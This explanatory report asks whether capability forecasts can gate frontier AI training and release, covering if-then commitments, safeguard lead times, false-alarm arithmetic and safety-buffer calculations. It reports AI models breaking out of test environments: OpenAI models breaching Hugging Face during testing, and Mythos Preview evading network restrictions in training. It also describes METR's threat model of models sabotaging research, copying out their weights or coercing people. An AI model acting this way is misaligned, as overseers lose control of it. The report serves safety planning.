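# Whether AI capability forecasts can be reliable enough to gate training and release

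## What it means to gate AI development on a forecast

A capability forecast is a prediction of what an AI model will be able to do, made before the model exists or before its training ends, and ideally stated with a probability. A gate is a decision point at which training, internal use or release goes ahead only if a stated condition holds. Gating AI development on a forecast means that a developer or regulator uses the prediction to decide whether to let the work continue, hold it back, or require safeguards first.

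Capability forecasts matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Some of these models' abilities could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Safeguards are expensive and some take years to build, so developers want to know early whether they will need them. Developers usually learn what a model can do by building it and then testing it. A forecast would give them this information sooner, if anyone could make one reliable enough.

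### How developers make a frontier model

AI development goes in stages, though they overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data, then use it to pretrain the model. During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network (its weights) to reduce the mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

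The model's pretraining loss is its average error at this prediction task, so lower is better. Compute, short for computing power, usually means the number of calculations in a training run, and it is the common measure of a run's size. During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which they can run and test like any other model.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish, and post-training makes it useful. One form of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, such as radiological images, to improve the model in one field. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing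 share of recent gains to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. A forecast that covers only pretraining therefore omits much of what determines the finished model's abilities.

A developer can then use the model for its own research and programming before any outsider has access. Most leading companies release a model by letting customers use it over the internet while keeping the weights, so they can later withdraw it. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and cannot recall the copies once people have them.

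Testers often measure a model's capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of software security flaws on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type. Without retraining the model, other researchers then put it inside better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of these flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

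### If-then commitments

Most proposals for gates follow a pattern that Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called an if-then commitment. A developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or further development if the safeguards are not ready. A regulator could impose the same rule by law.

In Karnofsky's weapons example, capability X is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Safeguards Y have two parts. The developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice,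 and it must store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. Companies more often use the term "capability threshold" in their documents, and people in the field also say "red line".

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, formulated the idea of if-then commitments in early 2023 with help from outside advisers, according to its policy director (Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). Part of the idea's appeal was political. People who expected dangerous AI within a few years and people who thought the whole worry was nonsense could accept the same promise, because it would require little beyond testing if the sceptics were right. Painter also saw company executives who had regarded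 security as good publicity realise that a lack of it might one day stop them from building their next model, and hire accordingly.

The if-then commitment began partly as a way to avoid forecasting, since a test result triggers the action and nobody has to agree on a date. But the "then" half still requires forecasts. Karnofsky imagines a company that forecasts that models will have the tripwire capability in N years and staffs its security team to be ready by then. He also recommends a safety buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it has clearly arrived. Setting that buffer requires an estimate of how fast models will close the remaining distance. The company frameworks that grew out of the idea, which METR has compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, set times for testing and conditions for halting, and they face the same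 problem.

### Testing a model and forecasting one

Discussions of AI safety often fail to distinguish between testing a finished model, testing checkpoints during training, and forecasting before training starts. Karnofsky's weapons example shows how differently these help a decision-maker. Suppose a developer has made the commitment in that example and is about to train a model far larger than its last.

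A developer could wait until the model is finished and test it then. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make a biological weapon, and compare them with a group that had no AI. Nobody will run that experiment because it is too dangerous. Testers can instead use a laboratory task with a harmless organism or, much more often, a set of questions that are easier than the real job. A model that does badly on easy questions would probably be little help in making a weapon, but testers may have failed to elicit everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a success establishes a lower bound on a model's abilities, but a failure doesn't establish an upper bound. The developer can still use such results to decide about release if it accepts some doubt, but they come too late for the decision to train.

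A developer could instead run the same tests on checkpoints. If a copy from halfway through the run already answers the hard questions, the developer can stop there and strengthen its defences. A poor result is harder to use, because it describes only the checkpoint, and half of pretraining and all of the reinforcement learning are still to come. A developer that takes a poor result to mean it can safely continue until the next test is forecasting what the model will be able to do by then.

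Barnett and Thiergart argue that this unspoken forecast assumes that easier abilities appear before the dangerous one, that testers can measure them, and that the gap is long enough for a scheduled test to fall inside it. They consider these assumptions unjustified. For example, if some third factor produced both the easier ability and the dangerous one, the two could arrive together without warning. This is a sound objection to treating a buffer as a guarantee, but it doesn't settle how often abilities arrive together, which researchers can measure.

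The developer could instead try to forecast the result before training starts. It might conclude that the finished model has a 20% chance of reaching the weapons threshold, and then train a smaller model, improve its security first, or go ahead knowing the risk. Because the model does not exist yet, the developer cannot examine it and has to infer everything from other models.

Such inference has worked well for some quantities. In 2023 OpenAI described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) how it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to scale:

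L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of compute, L(C) is the loss at that amount, a and b are constants fitted to the small models, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the big run began, used no partial results from it, and came very close.

But the weapons commitment concerns what a novice could accomplish with the model's help, and a developer who predicted the final loss perfectly would still need a way to infer this from the loss. Loss tends to fall smoothly during training, while some abilities appear abruptly, so a good forecast of loss does not guarantee a good forecast of abilities.

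### Why testing alone may come too late

Testing before sale is enough for most products, such as cars, because they do little harm before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI, by contrast, can do harm before release. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and employees can misuse it in secret. A model that acts on its own could pursue aims its developers never intended, possibly during training. Taking a model offline ends misuse by customers, but thieves can still steal the weights, even if the company also stops training the model. METR therefore wants developers to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to get better at forecasting capabilities before training.

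In January 2025, METR's premise that models can cause harm before release was mostly hypothetical. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models, acting autonomously during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, which paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer, acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The breach bears out METR's premise, but it is weaker support for forecasting as the remedy, because better isolation of the test environment might have prevented it without any forecast. OpenAI then put much of its effort into isolation.

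The stronger case for forecasting is that some security measures take much longer to build than a model takes to train. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) sets out draft requirements for protecting models against the most capable state hackers. It concentrates on measures that an organisation must plan years in advance, such as special buildings and new security features in chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile (90% confidence interval about 6 to 14 months), because algorithms and chips improve so fast that a developer does better to start later with better ones. A company that learned from its first checkpoint that it needed the highest level of security would therefore finish training the model well before the building was ready.

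Building the slow safeguards now, without relying on forecasts, could take many people away from other work. Painter mentions someone at a small company who thought that meeting advanced security requirements might mean taking all 30 of its people off their research. A large company can absorb more, but it too will want some evidence that the danger is coming before it commits the staff, and years ahead, only a forecast can provide that evidence. The forecast need not be perfect to be useful. Karnofsky notes that many different threats call for the same measures, above all strong protection of weights, which gives some support to building those safeguards now.

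### The question in testable form

Whether AI capabilities can be predicted well enough depends on the decision the forecast is for. Some method has to predict the ability relevant to that decision accurately enough and early enough to act on. Because the stakes differ between decisions, a forecast too rough to justify halting a training run might still justify hiring a security team.

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that accurate forecasting requires tracking every relevant factor that will change between today's models and the next ones, and knowing how those factors turn into abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible, particularly if the law requires developers to report honestly. But knowing the factors is of little use without an accurate model of the abilities they produce.

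A forecasting method can be accurate and still give too little notice. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports experiments on when abilities appear during training. Two warning signals tracked when an ability appeared equally well, with a correlation of 0.977. One gave a median of 975 training steps' notice, where a step is one update of the model's weights, while the other, a rule based on loss, gave 50.

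The same paper says a fair score requires the forecaster to commit to a prediction in advance and attach calibrated uncertainty, so that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. The scorer must then measure the lead time at a fixed rate of false alarms and include training runs in which the ability never arrives, because otherwise a method that always predicted danger would look excellent.

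The evidence on whether any method passes comes partly from backtests, which build forecasts on older or smaller models and score them against newer or larger ones. It also comes from fine-tuning experiments, measurements taken early in training runs, trends in the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and expert predictions. The remaining evidence comes from the experience of developers whose models reached their thresholds in 2025 and 2026, and from how drug trials and chemical engineering handle increases in dose and scale.

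## The decisions a forecast would inform and the notice each one needs

A forecast comes early enough if the developer can have the necessary safeguard ready before the harm becomes possible. The notice a developer needs therefore depends on the decision it faces and how long the relevant safeguard takes to build.

### What each decision can still change

While a company is funding and designing a training run, it can still change almost everything, including the size of the run, the data, the chips and the building that will house them. Dropping the plan would waste some staff time and perhaps forfeit a contract for chips. No weights exist yet to steal, but thieves could take the company's methods, which the research organisation RAND considers far harder to contain than weights because parts of them sit in code, documents, messages and employees' heads.

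Once pretraining starts, the developer can stop at any point and resume later from a checkpoint, but it cannot recover the money spent on compute, and idle chips are expensive. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Pretraining also creates a risk of theft as soon as a capable checkpoint exists. According to RAND, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

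Reinforcement learning is easier to do in stages. The developer chooses the tasks, the tools and how much of the network the model can reach, and a pause delays training by weeks (OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 lasted two). But the model takes actions during this training, so it can cause harm even without users. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, sometimes got round network restrictions during training to download data that made its task easier. According to its system card, the test report that accompanies a model, it tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only for its task, so the harm was slight, but a check at release could not have prevented it.

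First internal use gives the model access to the company's own code and systems. The company can restrict or withdraw this access within minutes, but its staff will then work more slowly. According to METR, a badly behaved model could at this stage sabotage AI research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or recruit human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before anyone uses the results.

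The dates in the Mythos case support METR's argument that a gate at public release comes too late. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Selected partners got access on 7 April, and the public got a model of the same class on 9 June. A gate at public release would have come 15 weeks after internal use began.

Anthropic did have an earlier gate. The model had improved so much during training that the company, for the first time with any model, held it back from internal use as an agent for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. They found no sign of coherent hostile goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitoring of the model's internal use. Anthropic concluded in a review that the one-day window had encouraged testers to look for blatant failures, and that they should have rehearsed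 the tests on an earlier version. An earlier gate is therefore of limited use if its tests are hurried, and more notice would have allowed the rehearsal.

In a limited release, the developer chooses its customers, watches what they do and can cut them off. Stopping the release costs the developer revenue and, if the model is good at hacking, also takes away defenders' head start. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. People outside the company could then misuse the model. It could also damage a partner's systems, so Anthropic urged partners to be careful about running it unmonitored.

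After general release, anyone can try to misuse the model. The developer can still tighten its filters, ban users or withdraw the model, although withdrawal breaks whatever customers have built on it. Delaying release may achieve less than it seems to, because a competitor may soon release a similar model.

A developer cannot undo a release of weights, and RAND notes that securing particular copies has no value after that. Other people will keep improving the model, so this decision also needs a different kind of forecast, one that allows for years of gains like those GPT-4 Turbo got from better supporting software.

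### How long the safeguards take

**Misuse classifiers** are programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report dated 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class. It said that it had improved the safeguards "over the past few months" and that they still blocked some harmless requests. The gap between the restricted and public releases was nine weeks, based on their dates, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives it as less than three months.

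The documented figure of two or three months comes from Anthropic, which already had classifiers against biological and chemical misuse, so a developer starting from nothing would need longer. The figure also measures the time until Anthropic was satisfied with its safeguards, which may differ from the time until they were good enough. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, called reliable refusal of harmful requests an open problem that researchers might not solve on any particular schedule.

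**Protection of weights.** The usual scale comes from the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts. It has five security levels, according to the strongest attackers a system could probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort
- SL3: criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders
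- SL4: most standard operations by leading state hackers
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states

Nevo and colleagues list urgent measures, most of which they judge feasible within about a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Reaching SL5, the level meant to withstand the most capable attackers, might take five years and was not possible in 2024. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* guessed in 2025 that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, the middle of the scale.

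Later estimates for SL5 are somewhat shorter. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year US government effort, including secure data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard, founded in March 2025, is aiming for 2028 or 2029. All these estimates are for something nobody had yet built, and the experts in the RAND study disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

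The buildings and the chips take the longest, and Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to approach chip makers while designs can still be changed. They aim to do this work in advance so that a company could put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. A very secure site for running finished models could serve as a stopgap if a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that proven technology is already enough to build such sites, if users accept limited connectivity and fixed software. A site like this could hold a dangerous model for a few government uses, but could not be used to train one.

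**Outside testers.** The slowest tests involve people. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its expert attacks and its trials with biology PhD graduates on an earlier version of the model because these tests took so long, and relied on automated tests to show that the versions were comparable. Karnofsky proposes that developers design the hardest tests that anyone could run within "a year or so", such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. The year is his rough planning figure, which nobody has measured.

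**Patching software.** A model that can find and exploit flaws is less dangerous if software makers fix the flaws first. The finder conventionally gives them 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic's progress report gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, but at the time of the report, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The average leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, so it is a poor guide to how long the slow ones take. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

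Three months later, the backlog remained. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months, and 2,096 that maintainers had received but not confirmed as fixed. At that pace, clearing the list would take more than four years. These figures are uncertain, though. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, which would roughly halve the estimate, and maintainers rated far fewer of the flaws as serious than Claude did. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) also objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its data.

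Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. But a patch protects only the people who install it. RAND describes a breach at the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw whose patch had been available for over two years.

**Passing a rule.** The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, more than four years later. An executive order can be quicker but is easier to undo. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rules were final.

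### Setting decisions against safeguards

The table shows the slowest response each decision may require if a forecast indicates serious danger. "Documented" means the figure comes from actual events, often only one.

| Decision | Slowest necessary response | Notice needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund and design a run | SL5 buildings and chips | 2 to 5 years, or 6 months if the groundwork exists | Estimates (Nevo and colleagues; Nevo; Thiergart and colleagues) |
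| Start pretraining | Urgent measures to protect weights | About 1 year | Estimate (Nevo and colleagues) |
| Start or enlarge reinforcement learning | Isolating and monitoring the training environment | Some weeks | Rough estimate, given OpenAI's two-week pause |
| First internal use | Preparing the hardest tests and the people to run them | Up to about 1 year | Estimate (Karnofsky) |
| Limited release | Choosing partners and arranging monitoring | About 6 weeks | Estimate, from the documented gap between internal use and limited release of Mythos Preview |
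| General release, most kinds of misuse | Misuse classifiers | 2 to 3 months | Documented, one company (Axios) |
| General release, hacking ability | Patching widely used software | More than 5 months | Documented minimum (Garrity) |
| Release of weights | Patching and other defences outside the company | More than 5 months, with no known upper limit | Documented minimum for patching (Garrity) |
| Any of these, if it needs a new law | Legislation | About 4 years | Documented, EU AI Act |

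The notice should be counted back from the moment the harm becomes possible, which may come before the decision people usually associate with it. Protection against state hackers, for example, has to be in place when the developer saves the first dangerous checkpoint, long before release. A forecast made at the start of pretraining gives about nine months' notice, plus the time post-training takes. That is enough to improve classifiers and perhaps to prepare testers, but not to construct new buildings or pass a law. A forecast for those would have to cover models nobody has designed yet. Doing the groundwork early, as Thiergart and colleagues propose, would reduce the notice needed for SL5 from years to months, and forecasting months ahead is easier.

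### Telling governments before training

Governments and outside testers can use this time only if they know a run is coming. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, the details they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that before a run companies could share its start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the data, the location and security of the computing cluster, the testers and the time they will have, and the capability level the company expects.

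Belfield argues mainly that others could then prepare. Testers could keep staff free for the end of training, and security agencies could help protect the cluster from spies. Governments could also check a company's forecast against its inputs. If a company predicted a modest model but planned an enormous training run, officials could ask why.

He considers three drawbacks. Paperwork is a burden, but a small one compared with the cost of a training run, and he thinks companies already have the information. Competitors could learn about release dates and spending, and attackers could learn where a cluster is and how its owner protects it. To address these last two risks, he suggests publishing a limited version and giving the full one only to governments.

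The argument about the burden is convincing for dates and compute, which a company must know to book its chips. It is weaker for the expected capability level, because a company may have no forecast worth sharing, and Belfield accepts that surprises happen during training. But the dates are useful even without a capability forecast, because testers then know when to be ready.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes another kind of notice during development. Developers would report the simpler skills that a dangerous ability depends on as soon as they found them in a model, and government AI safety institutes would warn one another, classifying the information if necessary. How much notice this gave would depend on how long a model takes to get from the simpler skills to the dangerous ability.

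## How accurate a forecast must be and how large a buffer it needs

A forecast can be early enough and still be too inaccurate to act on. How accurate it must be depends on how serious the consequences of each kind of mistake would be.

### When a forecast justifies delay

Suppose a developer can either go ahead with a model now or delay it until better safeguards are ready. Delay has a cost K, which includes lost revenue, idle chips and benefits that reach users later. Let p be the probability that the model crosses the capability threshold. Let H be the harm that the delay would avoid, on average, if the model does cross. Going ahead then has an expected cost of p × H, and delay is the better choice when this exceeds K, which means when

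p > K/H

If a crossing would do twice as much harm as a delay, the developer should delay only when a crossing is more likely than not. If it would do 100 times as much harm, the developer should delay at any probability above 1%.

H includes only the harm that delay prevents. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, or the safeguards will be no better after the wait, H is small and the trigger rises. So people who agree about how dangerous a model is can disagree about whether to delay it.

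A 1% trigger is very demanding because an error that hardly anyone would notice, such as forecasting 0.5% when the right figure is 2%, can reverse the decision. Checking for such errors takes a long record. If a forecaster gave each of 100 models a 1% chance of crossing and none crossed, that would be weak evidence of good calibration, because the same thing would happen about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 3%. Ruling out a true rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 models without a crossing. No single developer trains that many frontier models, and models of one generation are too similar to count as independent tests.

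Estimates of H are even harder to check. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that there have been few AI incidents to learn from, so estimates of harm rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a public agency run AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one to twelve months. A high estimate would trigger a pause, which would end once the estimate had fallen and stayed down. Disasters are too rare to show whether the systems are accurate, so the systems would also forecast release dates, benchmark results of unreleased models and minor security incidents, which happen often enough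 to score.

This would expose a bad forecaster quickly. It is less useful for identifying a forecaster whose 1% estimates can be trusted, since someone could predict release dates and benchmark scores well without knowing how often a capable model leads to an attack. In Abaluck's own analysis, the best AI forecasters of 2025 and 2026 roughly matched the median member of the public and did worse than people with proven forecasting records. He names only one probability that would clearly require action, a 10% chance of human extinction within a year, and leaves the lower triggers to further work.

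### Limits on acceptable risk

Other industries often settle the trade-off between K and H in advance with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. Koessler and colleagues collect examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A threshold for AI might limit how much a model increases the probability that criminals cause a certain amount of damage.

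A company that sets such a limit beforehand cannot see the estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It can also treat hacking and biological weapons consistently, because the limit uses the same unit for both. But if a company may release a model only when the estimated risk is low, it has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps towards a biological attack, so that nobody controls the overall estimate.

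They conclude that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which they can test for. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also favors capability thresholds, and adds that experts should agree on them before the test instead of arguing about them afterwards.

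This is sensible as long as capabilities are easier to measure than harm, but uncertainty about harm still affects where to put the capability threshold. Experience in other fields offers little guidance. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues found range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Since limits differ this much even for familiar dangers, choosing K/H for AI will be partly a political decision.

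### What false alarms do to a gate

A forecast can miss a model that crosses the threshold or wrongly flag one that doesn't. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 models cross the threshold, and that the forecast catches 90% of those but also flags 20% of the rest.

| | Cross the threshold | Do not cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast raises an alarm | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Forecast raises no alarm | 5 | 760 | 765 |
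| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 235 alarms, or 19%, are true, because far more models stay below the threshold than cross it. One in ten crossings triggers no alarm.

The probability of a crossing is 19% after an alarm and 0.65% without one. The forecast is therefore worth having only if the trigger, K/H, lies between these two figures, because only then does an alarm change the right decision. This means that the harm must be between about 5 and 153 times the loss from delay. If the harm is smaller, the developer should go ahead even after an alarm, and if the harm is larger, the developer should delay even without one.

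When a missed crossing does 100 times as much harm as a delay costs, the forecast is barely accurate enough to be useful. Delaying all 1,000 models would cost 1,000K. Following the forecast costs 735K, made up of 235K in delays and 500K in harm from the five missed crossings. If the forecast caught 80% of crossings instead of 90%, the total would be 1,230K, and the developer would do better to delay every model. The forecast has to catch about 85% of crossings to break even with delaying every model.

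If the developer delayed only when two independent forecasts of this quality both raised an alarm, the share of alarms that were true would rise to about half. But the developer would miss 19% of crossings, and the total cost would rise to about 1,030K. Requiring confirmation is a poor policy when a miss is so much worse than a delay.

These calculations assume that the developer acts on every alarm, which is unlikely if four in five are false. About a third of the time, the first five alarms would all be false. The developer would then have delayed five models for no visible benefit while its competitors went ahead, and its managers could reasonably question delaying a sixth. They might raise the threshold for an alarm or look for a more reassuring forecaster. Even if the forecast were as accurate as claimed, the developer would be unable to distinguish it from a bad one.

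Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run deeper tests. These steps cost far less than a delay, so a company can tolerate many more false alarms if it starts with them. Alarms are also more likely to be correct as models approach the threshold. If 20% of models crossed it instead of 5%, 53% of the same forecast's alarms would be correct.

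### Calculating the buffer

A company that relies on tests must begin work on safeguards when a model reaches an alert threshold, a level of the dangerous ability below the capability threshold. The company has to decide how large to make the gap between the two thresholds, called the safety buffer.

The worst case is a model that falls just short of the alert threshold on the day of a test. Abilities then grow unnoticed until the next test, and go on growing while the company puts its safeguards in place. The buffer must cover both periods. If T is the interval between tests, R the response time and D the time in which the measured ability doubles, the necessary buffer, counted in doublings, is

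b = (T + R)/D + e + m

Here e is an allowance for ability that the tests fail to elicit, and m is a margin for error. The alert threshold is the capability threshold divided by 2^b.

If a developer tests every three months and takes six months to respond, an ability can grow for nine months before the response is in place. Six months is the response time Thiergart and colleagues hope to achieve for the highest security level once the groundwork exists. An ability that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2.4 in nine months, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 4.8. Adding one doubling for elicitation raises these factors to about 4.9 and 9.5, before any margin for error.

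A common measure for AI agents is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes human experts when an agent can complete it with a given probability. If the capability threshold were a time horizon of eight hours, the company would have to start work when models reached about 100 minutes in the slower case and 50 minutes in the faster one.

The next table repeats the calculation for other response times from the previous section, with the same three-month test interval and one doubling for elicitation. All the numbers are illustrative.

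| Response | Time needed | Buffer if ability doubles every 7 months | Buffer if ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve misuse classifiers | 3 months | 3.6 times | 5.7 times |
| Reach the highest security level, groundwork done | 6 months | 4.9 times | 9.5 times |
| Take urgent measures to protect weights | 1 year | 8.8 times | 27 times |
| Reach the highest security level from the start | 5 years | about 1,000 times | about 110,000 times |

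In the last row, the alert threshold for an eight-hour capability threshold would be a task of less than 30 seconds, which models passed long ago. No alert threshold can give five years' notice at these rates of growth, so a company has to start work that takes that long in response to a forecast or as a precaution. More frequent testing would not help much, because most of the buffer comes from the response time.

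The margin for error matters because the doubling time is also a forecast. If a company planned for a doubling time of seven months and the actual time was four, its buffer of 4.9 would cover about five months of growth instead of nine, so its safeguards would be nearly four months late.

The formula also assumes that the ability grows smoothly and can meaningfully be said to double. Task length can double, but a model that scores 80% on a benchmark isn't twice as capable as one that scores 40%. Companies have mostly left such calculations out of their published policies, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for referring to a "safety buffer" without describing it.

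### How much ability tests leave out

The allowance of one doubling for elicitation was a guess. Evidence about the real figure comes from experiments that improve a model's performance without repeating its pretraining.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures improvements made after training by how much extra training compute would have raised the score equally. For example, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper therefore proposes a safety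 buffer for enhancements not yet invented.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The survey relied on published results, and researchers may have chosen benchmarks that favored their methods. Developers have also since built many of the techniques into their models. In addition, a company cannot put a fivefold gain in compute into the buffer formula without knowing how many doublings of ability that compute would produce.

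Once a developer has trained a model well, outsiders may not be able to improve it much. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate from about 5% to about 30%. METR then added better prompts, better tools and a second model to choose among possible actions. These raised the rate to 38%, but the gain was small enough that it could have been chance.

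More recent evidence concerns how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, testers let an agent use on each task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the effect of raising this budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking tasks. The time horizon of the most capable models, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours to about 14, which is a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings. Allowing for this increase instead of the single doubling would raise the buffers of 4.9 and 9.5 to 17 and 33.

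Tests with small token budgets also underestimate how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If a company measured a doubling time of four months with small budgets, the true figure might be two and a half months. Time horizons would then grow twelvefold in nine months, rather than 4.8-fold.

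METR (2026) got a very different result in software engineering. Quadrupling the token budget of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed the model's time horizon. Running Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in their developers' own programming tools instead of METR's general-purpose software didn't help significantly either. METR's starting budget was three times as large as AISI's, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

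How much a larger token budget helps also depends on the type of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Larger budgets than usual added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and 0.3 on HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In a separate test on two simulated networks, AISI saw gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and performance had not levelled off.

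AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. Hacking is one such case, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has succeeded. A single buffer for all dangerous abilities would therefore be too small for hacking or needlessly large for something else. A company can also reduce the buffer by raising the compute budget in its tests until the score stops improving, which costs money but leaves less to estimate.

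Even a thorough test can't measure the gains from techniques invented later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements were equivalent to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. A doubling time measured across successive models already includes such progress, so a company that adds it separately would count it twice. The exception is a model whose weights have been stolen or published, because other people can keep improving it. Davidson and colleagues note that a developer who keeps control of a model and monitors how customers use it needs a smaller buffer.

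### Limiting speed

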